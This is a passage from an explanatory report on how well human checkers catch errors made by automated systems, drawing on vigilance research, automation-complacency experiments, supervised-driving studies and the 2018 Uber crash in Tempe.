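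A person and a machine can also miss the same problems without influencing each other, if the same cases are difficult for both, as happens with separately written versions of a program. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) modelled this for breast cancer screening in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*. A computer aid marks suspicious features on an X-ray, and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. The aid is meant to catch what the reader overlooks, but the reader also has to find any suspicious features it fails to mark. The model covers missed cancers but not false alarms.

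In the simplest version, the reader and the aid search the X-ray separately, and the covariance formula for two programs applies to the cancers that both miss. But Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers keep their own search separate from the aid's marks, so they built a second version that allows for any influence of the aid on the reader. It uses one miss rate for the reader on cancers that the aid has marked and another on cancers that it has missed.

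The worked example uses invented but realistic figures. The aid misses 7% of easy cancers and 41% of difficult ones. When the aid misses a cancer, the reader also misses it in 18% of easy cases and 90% of difficult ones. When the aid marks a cancer, the reader still misses it in 14% of easy cases and 40% of difficult ones. In ordinary screening, 90% of the cancers are easy.

The reader catches only 54% of the cancers that the aid misses. Difficult cancers, of which the reader misses 90%, are only 10% of all cancers but 39% of those that the aid misses. The reader misses 18% of the other cancers, so weighting the two rates by the aid's misses gives a miss rate of 46%. Weighting them by how common each type of cancer is would give a miss rate of 25% and overstate the catch rate as 75%. Measuring checkers on a typical sample of work will produce the same overestimate whenever the machine's errors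 are concentrated in hard cases, so it is better to test them on cases that the machine got wrong.

The model also predicts that improving the aid would help most with difficult cancers. The reader and the aid together miss 18.9% of cancers. If the aid missed a tenth as many easy cancers, that figure would fall only to 18.7%, because readers find most of those cancers anyway. The same improvement on difficult cancers would bring it down to 17.1%. Even a perfect aid would leave it at 16.6%, since readers sometimes dismiss cancers that the aid has marked. These predictions assume that readers' behaviour stays the same, but Strigini and colleagues warn that readers may become less attentive if they notice that the aid has improved.

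The gap between 90% and 40% for difficult cancers could appear even if readers ignored the aid, because the group may include some cancers that both usually find and others that both usually miss. The gap therefore does not prove that readers were misled when the aid left a cancer unmarked. If they were misled, hiding the aid's output until they have reached their own decision may help. If the cases are hard for both, the checker needs different evidence, such as another type of scan.

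### When nobody can measure the dependence

A very reliable machine makes too few errors for anyone to measure how many a checker would miss. Engineers have the same difficulty with pairs of protection systems, where an accident happens only if both fail. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) describes a case in which the two failure rates were 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The engineers multiplied these rates to claim that both systems would fail only once in a million demands. They knew the systems might not fail independently, but argued that they had set the individual rates high enough to compensate. Littlewood and Povyakalo were sceptical, because that argument requires knowing how pessimistic the rates are and how strong the dependence is.

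Their alternative is for an assessor to state a doubt, D, which is the probability that the two systems fail together more often than independent ones would. If the systems are no worse than independent, their joint failure rate is at most the product of the individual rates, a and b. If they are worse, the joint rate can still be no higher than that of the better system, a. The assessor can therefore use this as a safe upper bound:

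ab(1 − D) + aD

For two systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands, a 10% doubt about their independence gives a bound of about 1 in 10,000 on joint failure. That is a hundred times worse than the product of their failure rates, and nearly all of the bound comes from the doubt. After 2,000 demands without a joint failure, the bound falls to about 2 in 100,000, because strongly dependent systems would probably have failed together by then. Lower initial doubt greatly reduces the testing needed. For systems with failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, supporting a claim of one in a million takes 43,667 failure-free demands if the doubt is 10%, but only 1,055 if it is 1%.

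Littlewood and Povyakalo designed the bound for software, so it applies only roughly to a human check. A person's performance varies from day to day, and wrong overrides have to be added separately. Littlewood and Rushby's simpler rule for a possibly perfect backup doesn't help here, because nobody would claim that a human checker might be perfect.

With those reservations, applying the bound means multiplying the catch rate that the checker would have if independent by 1 − D. In the example, a doubt of 10% lowers the catch rate from 0.9 to 0.81 and raises the total from 60 harms to 69. The algebra is the same as THERP's, with doubt in place of the degree of dependence, so a doubt of 50% has the same effect as high dependence. Since the break-even catch rate is about 0.5, the better checker is still worth having if the doubt is below 44%. For a checker with an independent catch rate of 0.6,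 the limit is only 17%.

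## Estimate how many failures a person watching will notice

The catch rates in the example, 90% and 33%, were assumptions. Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how often people notice rare events, first in people watching a simple display and later in people watching a machine. People noticed between about a third and nearly all of the failures, depending mainly on what else they had to do, how rare the failures were and how easy they were to see.

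### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his clock test, a pointer moved round a dial in regular steps, and people had to report each time it jumped two steps at once. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the crews of armoured vehicles, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

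Other laboratories found the same pattern. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, presents results from three of them, which all used about 30 signals an hour. In one, people detected about 85% of signals at the start and 75% at the end. In the other two, they started at around 70% and ended just above 50%. The decline usually ends within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15 minutes. An experiment lasting an hour or two therefore measures most of the decline from a single spell of watching.

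The decline is worse for some signals than for others. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had students watch 16 simulated aircraft for two hours. Sometimes three Xs replaced an aircraft's displayed altitude. The students never missed this, and they noticed it as quickly at the end as at the beginning. They also had to spot pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, which meant comparing numbers. Without a computer aid, this took them an average of 20 seconds in the first hour and 30 in the second. A person watching may therefore keep noticing errors that are obvious at a glance while getting worse at spotting those that take some thought.

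### Missing an error or hesitating to report it

A watcher may miss more signals because they have become worse at telling a signal from the background, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. They may also need stronger evidence before they report anything, or they may have stopped looking. Researchers still disagree about how much each contributes. In many experiments, false alarms fall along with correct detections, which suggests that people have become more reluctant to report. But daydreaming also reduces both, so reluctance and inattention are hard to tell apart.

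The distinction matters for the harm formula because a reluctant checker also makes fewer wrong overrides. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment, assumes that each case gives the checker some evidence that the machine is wrong. The amount of evidence follows one bell curve for correct decisions and another, with a higher average, for errors. The checker intervenes when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations.

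The better checker in the example catches 90% of errors and wrongly overrules 1 in 10,000 correct decisions, giving a sensitivity of 5.0. If this person raises their threshold until they wrongly overrule only 1 in 100,000, their catch rate falls to 77%, but total harm falls from 60 to 28 per million decisions. They miss 13 more errors but make 90 fewer wrong overrides, each of which does half as much harm as a missed error. If the checker instead keeps the original threshold but stops looking half the time, correct and wrong overrides both halve and total harm rises to 80.

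These figures are only illustrative, because real evidence may not follow bell curves this far from their centres. They do show that a check with a lower catch rate can be more useful.

### The prevalence effect

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in X-rays of luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in 100 did.

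Reluctance also seems to explain much of this. *The vigilance decrement* describes an experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which people looked at rows of six disks and reported any row with one slightly larger disk. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%, and when it was higher, people made more correct reports and more false ones. It is sensible to doubt a faint impression of something that is almost never there.

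Professionals show the same effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, and missed only 12%. They had the skill to find many of the cancers missed during screening.

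These radiologists reviewed cases one by one, with no machine's answer to check. Their 70% catch rate is still a reason to doubt an assumed rate of 90% for a trained reviewer. Cancer in screening is also far more common than the example machine's errors.

### Watching a machine while doing other work

A person who watches a machine usually has other things to do, and this makes a large difference to how many failures they notice. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants had to keep the aircraft on target and manage its fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to catch these.

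For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, with the routine detecting either about 88% or about 56% of malfunctions. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels every 10 minutes. People caught 82% of the routine's failures when its reliability varied but only 33% when it was constant. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. Because the constant group included people with the less reliable routine, they may have missed failures as much because its reliability was constant as because of how reliable it was. A very reliable machine is also very consistent, so 33% is the relevant figure here.

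In a second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and people caught nearly all the failures whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The people who did badly in the first experiment could probably have detected the failures, but they were attending to the tracking and fuel tasks.

### When the machine fails only once

Even the better routine in that experiment missed about one malfunction in eight, so people were regularly reminded that it could fail. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) removed most of these reminders by giving 36 students only one failure in each 30-minute session.

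Students who had two other tasks caught 83% of failures in manual practice but only 42% once the automation was running. Two other groups only had to monitor, each with a different display. Their detection rates fell from 83% to 58% and from 100% to 88%. Students were also less likely to notice failures that came late in the session. Having a single task helped a good deal, but when failures were this rare, it no longer guaranteed that people would catch them.

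*Near-Perfect Automation* describes a similar test in which 73 people supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors, a missed target and a false alarm. Only 34% of the participants identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm, perhaps because an alarm gives a person something specific to examine. Participants' trust in the automation fell if they noticed the errors and rose if they didn't.

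An alarm does not always make an error easier to catch. *System Reliability, Trust, and Complacency in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* reports a simulation in which one group received a single incorrect alert and nobody in it rejected the alert. This is another reason to estimate the catch rate separately for each type of error.

People seem to get worse at noticing failures as they gain experience with a reliable machine. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The studies also tested whether people would notice a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, which deteriorated further as people gained experience with the system. Monitoring was also poorer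 on more demanding displays. A break can restore attention lost to the vigilance decrement, but it won't reverse the decline that comes with experience, because people will still remember that the machine has always been right.

### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Most of the people in these experiments were students or other volunteers. Research on professionals gives fewer usable catch rates but suggests that they have the same problems.

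In an experiment described by UC Santa Barbara, the psychologists Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler had 16 airline pilots monitor a simulated routine flight while the automation navigated and steered. The pilots found long periods of uninterrupted monitoring draining. Interruptions relieved the monotony but caused lapses, and the pilots' minds also wandered when nothing interrupted them.

Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, reviews an analysis of 143 aviation incidents reported between 1986 and 1992. The main problem was failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task. This is consistent with the laboratory contrast between people doing one task and people doing three. Gawron also describes an experiment in which pilots could use an automatic aid to sort characters into letters and numbers. A third of them kept using the aid throughout a period when it was failing.

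In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman tested fully qualified air traffic controllers with an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. The aid helped when it worked, but when it was imperfect, the controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. They relied on the aid too much despite their experience.

### Taking over after noticing

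A person who notices a failure may still have to do the machine's job, and someone who has only been watching may do it badly, as Bainbridge predicted. Taken together, eighteen experiments from 1990 onwards show that people with more automation did better while it worked but worse when it broke down and they had to resume the task by hand.

More automation tended to improve performance in routine operation and worsen it after a breakdown, with average rank correlations of 0.51 and −0.34. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that every increase in automation improved performance, and −1 that every increase made it worse. The correlations were stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90, when experiments compared a machine that only gathered or analysed information with one that also chose what to do, although only two of those experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown.

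These correlations show the direction of the effect but not its size, so they can't be converted into a catch rate. They matter most where correcting an error requires skill. A clerk who spots a bad loan decision can put the file aside, so catching the error depends mostly on noticing it. But a pilot who notices that the autopilot has failed must then fly the aircraft, so the share of failures that pilots notice overstates their catch rate.

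### When the machine slowly gets worse

Some machines get worse without failing outright. A camera gets dirty, for example, or the cases change and the software makes more mistakes. The watcher then has to notice that the error rate has changed, which is impossible to tell from a single error.

In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed how well 60 people could notice a drop in an automated aid's accuracy. The participants used the aid to check smartphone screens for scratches. Its accuracy started at either 75% or 90%, and in some runs it then fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants verified each result and pressed a button if they thought the aid had become less reliable.

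People needed time to notice a decline in the aid's accuracy, and by the end they needed a larger decline if the aid had started out better. After 20 screens, accuracy had to fall by more than 15 points for half the participants to report a decline, for both the 90% aid and the 75% aid. Those two estimates are extrapolations, because the researchers didn't test falls that large. After 100 screens, a fall of about 4.6 points was enough for the 90% aid, and about 2.5 points for the 75% aid.

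Part of this difference comes from how willing participants were to report a decline. Users of the 90% aid were slower to report one, but they also made fewer false reports. According to the equations Tan and colleagues fitted to the data, after 100 screens on which nothing had changed, a typical participant had a 31% chance of having reported a decline in the 75% aid, but only a 9% chance with the 90% aid.

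These participants knew that the aid might deteriorate, were watching for it and saw plenty of errors. A person watching a very reliable machine sees far fewer. If the machine in the example became ten times worse, its error rate would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A run of 100 decisions would still have a 90% chance of containing no errors, so even a perfect watcher would usually see no sign of the change. Detecting this kind of deterioration requires an audit that counts errors over many thousands of decisions.

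### An experiment that found no complacency

Thackray and Touchstone found that a computer aid had almost no effect on how well people noticed what it missed, although they had expected it to make people worse. Half of their 40 students had an aid that announced when two aircraft were at the same altitude on the same path. It failed to announce two conflicts, one early in the two-hour session and one near the end. Each group of 20 therefore had 40 chances to notice these conflicts. The students with the aid caught 35 (87.5%), and those without it caught 36 (90%).

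Students with the aid took 28 seconds to notice the early conflict, compared with 14 for those without it. By the end of the session the gap had shrunk to two seconds and was not statistically significant. Two hours of watching reduced detection more than the aid did. All the misses came in the last half hour, when 75% of students with the aid and 80% of those without it noticed the late conflict.

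With so few conflicts, the experiment could have missed a real loss of about 15 percentage points by chance. The conditions also made conflicts easier to catch. Thackray and Touchstone had told the students that the aid would miss a few conflicts and that catching these was an important part of their job. The students had no competing work like the tracking and fuel management in the 1993 experiment, and each conflict stayed on the screen for 90 seconds. The researchers warned against applying the result to systems that hardly ever fail.

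The experiment is still good evidence that watching a machine can work. It supports a higher estimate for people whose only job is watching, who know that the machine can fail, and who have a minute or more to notice. It provides little evidence about people who are also doing something else.

### Whether looking less is a mistake

The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency". He argued that missed failures do not prove that a person was monitoring badly, because someone with several things to watch cannot watch them all constantly. Even the best schedule for checking them will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers would have to show that the person checked less often than this schedule required.

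Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for 10 seconds, and an operator looks at the gauge every 30 seconds. The operator will catch only one fault in three, even without missing a look. Looking more often would catch more faults but take time from other tasks. The benefit of each look is the chance that a fault is showing, multiplied by the harm that catching it would prevent. If the machine becomes ten times more reliable, each look is worth a tenth as much, so the operator can reasonably look less often unless the faults also become more serious.

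*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tests Moray's argument. It calculates the best monitoring pattern for a flight simulation with one automated task and compares it with what people did in earlier experiments. In that simulation, the best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was, but people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. Sensible use of limited time therefore doesn't seem to explain all of their misses.

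Moray's argument is a good reason not to blame operators for missing failures, but it doesn't change how many they catch. A missed failure does the same harm whether or not the operator was careless. If anything, his argument makes low catch rates more believable, because even conscientious operators would have them.

### Laboratory failures are too frequent

Almost all of these experiments used machines that failed far more often than a safety-critical machine should. The students in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment had a failure every half hour. If the checker in the example sees one decision a minute, an error will come about once every 167 hours, or roughly once a month in a full-time job. If the machine made a tenth as many errors, the checker would wait most of a year between them.

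The prevalence effect and Bailey and Scerbo's results both suggest that people would catch fewer failures at these real rates, but nobody can safely extend the laboratory curves that far. A miss rate that rises from 7% to 30% as targets become 50 times rarer might then level off or keep rising.

Other differences between the laboratory and the workplace are reasons to raise the estimate. A pilot who misses a failure may die, while a volunteer loses nothing. Laboratory failures often last for seconds, while some real ones stay visible for hours and give the watcher many chances to notice. Those extra chances help less than they appear to, because a person who has explained away a sign once may do so again. The Royal Majesty's officers had 34 hours to notice a failure and still missed it. On balance, the rarity of real failures is a reason to lower the estimate, especially for errors visible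 only briefly.

### A catch rate for the example

When a person divides their attention between a reliable machine and other tasks or displays, the closest experiments found catch rates of 33%, 34% and 42%. Real failures are rarer, which could lower the rate, but some stay visible for longer, which could raise it, so a range of 20% to 50% is defensible. When a person has only one thing to watch, experiments with one or two failures per session found catch rates of 58% to 88%. After a similar allowance for rarity, 50% to 85% is reasonable, provided that the errors are visible and the person watches for short periods.

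In the running example, the machine alone causes 100 harms per million decisions. If the checker watches it while doing other work and still wrongly overrules 1 in 10,000 correct decisions, the total is 100 to 130 harms, so the check at best makes no difference. If the checker has nothing else to do, the total is 65 to 100. A checker who rarely sees an error may also be reluctant to intervene. If the checker therefore wrongly overrules only 1 in 100,000 correct decisions, the total falls to 55 to 85 with other work and 20 to 55 without it.

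## Allow for distraction: the evidence from supervised driving

The volunteers in those experiments had only the tasks the researchers gave them, but people who check a machine at work or in a car can find other things to do. In a Level 2 car, the automation steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and corrects its mistakes. Ordinary people do this every day with a phone within reach and no researcher in the car, which makes supervised driving the largest natural test of human checking. It is also a severe test, because the driver has only seconds to act. At 70 mph, a car travels more than 60 metres while its driver glances down for two seconds.

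### Failures in driving simulators

Simulators let researchers make the automation fail without hurting anyone. In the late 1990s, 20 people rode in a simulated car on an automated highway. In one test the automation failed, and drivers had to take over the speed control or they would end up 10 centimetres behind the car in front. Only half of them took over. With so few people, the true share could be from about 27% to 73%. The participants rated this condition the riskiest, so some of those who did nothing may have noticed the danger and expected the car to deal with it.

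In another simulator study, an alarm warned drivers of an imminent collision. They responded much later with the automation on than when driving by hand, perhaps because they were waiting for the alarm.

Attention fades during a drive, as it does in the laboratory. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people watch for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive. According to the radio station KTTZ, participants in this research had to tell cars stopped safely at junctions from cars sticking out into their lane, which the automation could not detect. Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018) reports that drivers detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning. They also reacted more slowly and found the job stressful. In a follow-up experiment, detection fell by up to 21%, according to Auto Dealer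 Today's *Study* (2019). These losses are about as large as those in the older vigilance experiments.

### A month with a car that steers itself

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent cars to volunteers for a month and filmed them driving.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) studied 29 drivers from the Boston area who used a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. Volvo updated the software twice during the research, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The table shows how much of their time on motorway-type roads the drivers spent on what the researchers call visual-manual activity, such as eating, grooming, handling a phone or using the car's controls.

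| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

The best-known result, that drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time with the system on, applies only to group C. Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it for the first two weeks, and more distracted after that. They seem to have been cautious until they got used to it. But in the second half of the month, group A used Pilot Assist for only about an hour and group B for 36 minutes, so a few long meals eaten while driving could account for much of the increase.

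Group C used the system for 26 hours, which makes its figures more reliable. These drivers spent more time on motorways and had the newest software. Their trainers emphasised the system's benefits, while the trainers of groups A and B emphasised its limitations. The study can't show which of these differences mattered, but the difference in training is relevant to any organisation that introduces a machine to its checkers by praising it.

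IIHS had already reported on group A in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). It originally said that drivers were more than twice as likely to be disengaged after a month with Pilot Assist. The researchers corrected this to more than three times after finding errors in how the video had been coded. The corrected figure agrees with the rise from 5.7% to 18.8% in the table, but it comes from the same ten people, so it is not independent evidence.

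A driver can eat a sandwich while watching the road, so time spent on these activities is not the same as time spent looking away. Drivers who are daydreaming are also counted as undistracted. Drivers chose when to switch the system on, and some may have done so because they wanted to eat or use their phone. In that case, part of the distraction would have happened without the system.

The other month-long study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), followed 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot. At the time, Autopilot gauged drivers' attention by the force of their hands on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, a message asked the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, the car beeped, and eventually slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

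The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 reminders. All but 72 ended at the first stage, before any sound played. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated ones fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the wheel and what would stop the reminder. In the seconds around first-stage reminders, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

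About half of the reminders came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel, so not every reminder was a sign of inattention. The sample was also small, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Mueller and colleagues analysed behaviour only around the reminders, so their study does not show how distracted people were during the rest of the drive.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the car, the employee and the company did.

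The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so the software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it switched, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

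Even then the car did not brake. To avoid braking hard for hazards that weren't there, Uber had programmed a one-second delay in which the software would check the hazard or the operator would take over. Uber was relying on the operator to respond to real emergencies, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. An alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to help.

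The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The last glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

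The operator had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a performance award a few months earlier. Uber banned phone use and had a camera pointed at her, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her videos before the crash. Managers usually looked at recordings only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, which should have warned Uber that the problem was not limited to a few careless people.

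Uber had removed two other protections. Until about five months before the crash, a second employee sat in the passenger seat to record unusual events. Uber gave that task to the driver so that it could run more cars. It also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, mainly because its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, and its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but it suggests that a simple automatic check would have been much more useful that night than the human one.

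The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address complacency as contributing factors. Although the operator broke the rules, a company that relies on a person to catch its machine's errors also has to check whether that person is watching.

### Whether supervised automation prevents crashes

Distracted drivers could still be safer overall if the automation prevents more crashes than their inattention causes. Insurance claims initially seemed to support this. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of IIHS, studied Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, and said early evidence indicated that it was preventing crashes (HLDI, 2019). Insurance-Canada.ca (2020) reported that the system was associated with 12% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles, but the sample was too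 small for the result to be statistically significant.

The claims data did not confirm this benefit. According to CleanTechnica (2024), these claims were 8% lower for Nissans with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. The results for BMW were similar. Edmunds reports that claims fell by 25% in BMWs with cruise control that kept a safe distance from the car ahead, and by almost the same amount in those that also steered.

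Claims data have serious limitations, according to IIHS, because they don't show whether the automation was on during a crash or what kind of road the car was on. Drivers mostly use these systems on fast roads, so a real benefit there could be hidden by the many minor crashes in car parks. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore compared police-reported rear-end and lane-departure crashes, the types the systems are most likely to prevent, but she didn't know whether the automation was on either. Edmunds reports that crash rates fell more for cars with partial automation than for cars with only the simpler features. IIHS nevertheless concluded that the automation in these cars had no additional safety benefit, and its president called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats", according to AutoInformed.

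Three kinds of difference make these comparisons hard to interpret:

- **Road:** motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a system that people use mainly on motorways will look safe even if it does nothing.
- **Driver:** people who pay for an expensive option may be older, richer or more careful than other drivers, and those who use it most may drive differently again.
- **Vehicle:** cars with the option are often newer or have other safety equipment, such as better headlights.

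The claims data would show no benefit if distraction cancelled out the safety gained from the automation, or if owners rarely switched the system on. The systems in these studies come from cars built between 2013 and 2019, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

Crash reports to NHTSA identify some crashes in which Level 2 systems were in use, but calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven with the system on. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that driverless Waymo taxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, a comparison that required mileage data from the company. Because the taxis had no drivers, this result does not show how a supervising driver affects safety. The best evidence would come from comparing the same cars on the same roads with attentive drivers, distracted drivers and no driver.

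### What manufacturers say

Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* reports that Tesla described its supervised system, Full Self-Driving, as "a guardian angel for you, and others on the road" while sharing a testimonial from a man with cerebral palsy, who said the system let him go wherever he wanted. Carscoops objects that these systems still need a capable, alert driver and are not designed to make up for an impairment. Such advertising may attract the people least able to check the system.

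Guy Mangiamele, whose firm tests cars, praised Tesla's progress but told reporters that the system would eventually make a mistake, perhaps after 500 or 1,000 miles. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would see one or two mistakes a month. Mistakes this rare encourage drivers to stop paying attention, even though they are still far too common to ignore.

The American football coach Kyle Shanahan had used Full Self-Driving for years before he crashed into oncoming traffic in 2026. He said he had wrongly assumed that the system was on when he bent down to pick up his phone. He broke several bones and took full responsibility. His habit of relying on the system seems to have contributed to the crash, but a count of crashes that happened with the system on would exclude it.

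Two-thirds of more than 1,000 transport specialists surveyed thought that advertising overstated what driver-assistance systems could do, according to Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026). A brake manufacturer paid for the survey, which measured opinions rather than crashes. But manufacturers who want to show that supervised driving is safer could publish comparisons of crash rates for similar roads, drivers and cars.

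### How looking away lowers the catch rate

A driver who looks away for a third of the time may miss fewer than a third of the failures, because some failures last long enough for the driver to look back and deal with them. The share missed depends on the share of time spent looking away (a), the average length of each spell (L), and the spare time (s), which is how long the driver can keep looking away after a failure appears and still respond in time.

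If failures come at random moments and the spells end at random, the chance that the driver looks back too late is a × e^(−s/L). The catch rate is then:

c(1 − ae^(−s/L))

Here c is the catch rate the same person would have if they never looked away. In Tempe, an attentive driver had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. If that takes one second, the driver had one to three seconds to spare. The table shows what share of c remains when a driver looks away a third of the time.

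| Spare time | Spells of 3 seconds | Spells of 18 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 76% | 68% |
| 3 seconds | 88% | 72% |
| 60 seconds | 100% | 99% |

The longer spells match the average length of a distracting activity in group C of the Volvo study. Those drivers probably glanced at the road in between, so the right-hand column is pessimistic for them. Drivers may also do better than the formula suggests if they look away mainly when the road is empty, or worse if they need time to understand what they see when they look back.

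In the running example, a checker with nothing else to do was estimated to catch 50% to 85% of errors. If this person looks away for a third of the time, in long spells, and errors are visible only briefly, the catch rate falls to about 33% to 57%. Wrong overrides also fall by a third, so total harm per million decisions changes from 65–100 to 77–100. For the more reluctant checker, who makes a tenth as many wrong overrides, total harm rises from 20–55 to 47–70. The estimate of 20% to 50% for people with other work already includes divided attention, so it should not be reduced again.

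### Whether cameras keep drivers watching

The cars in both month-long studies monitored drivers with sensors in the steering wheel, not with a camera. Many Tesla drivers learned to satisfy the sensor without paying more attention to the road, some by nudging the wheel with a knee. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes or head is harder to satisfy in this way, because it measures something closer to attention. But as Mueller and colleagues point out, no system on the market can detect what a driver is thinking, so a driver could face the road and still not notice what is on it.

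Drivers would probably learn the timing of a camera's warnings too, and take many short glances away instead of a few long ones, which would still be an improvement. In the table, when the driver has three seconds to spare, looking away for 3 seconds at a time instead of 18 raises the remaining catch rate from 72% to 88%, even though the total time spent looking away is the same. With only one second to spare, the gain is much smaller. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) makes a similar point, that short lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them has little value.

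There is some evidence that getting people to look back is useful. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) gave people visual tasks of different lengths and then showed them a road scene. Task length did not affect how often or how quickly people detected an imminent hazard. But participants only had to press a button, and the hazard was in plain view. Steering around it, or noticing a less obvious one, might take longer after a long distraction.

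After the Tempe crash, Uber installed cameras that sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. How much the chime helps depends largely on how soon it sounds. Sixteen of the Tempe operator's 23 glances away in the last three minutes before the crash were shorter than three seconds, so a chime set to three seconds would not have sounded for most of them. It would have sounded during her last glance, about three seconds before the impact, leaving her a second or two to look up, notice the woman and brake.

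The report to the supervisor might have helped more, because the operator's longer glances away from the road had begun well before the crash. Half an hour of video would have shown a manager that she was not watching the road. Uber also put a second person back in the car and kept Volvo's emergency braking on, so we could not credit any later improvement in safety to the cameras alone.

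## Allow for reviewers who defer to the machine or wrongly overrule it

Drivers supervising an automated car often miss its errors because they are looking elsewhere. A person reviewing decisions one at a time has to open each case before it goes ahead, but also sees the machine's answer, which can sway their own. Some reviewers accept wrong answers, and others reject correct ones.

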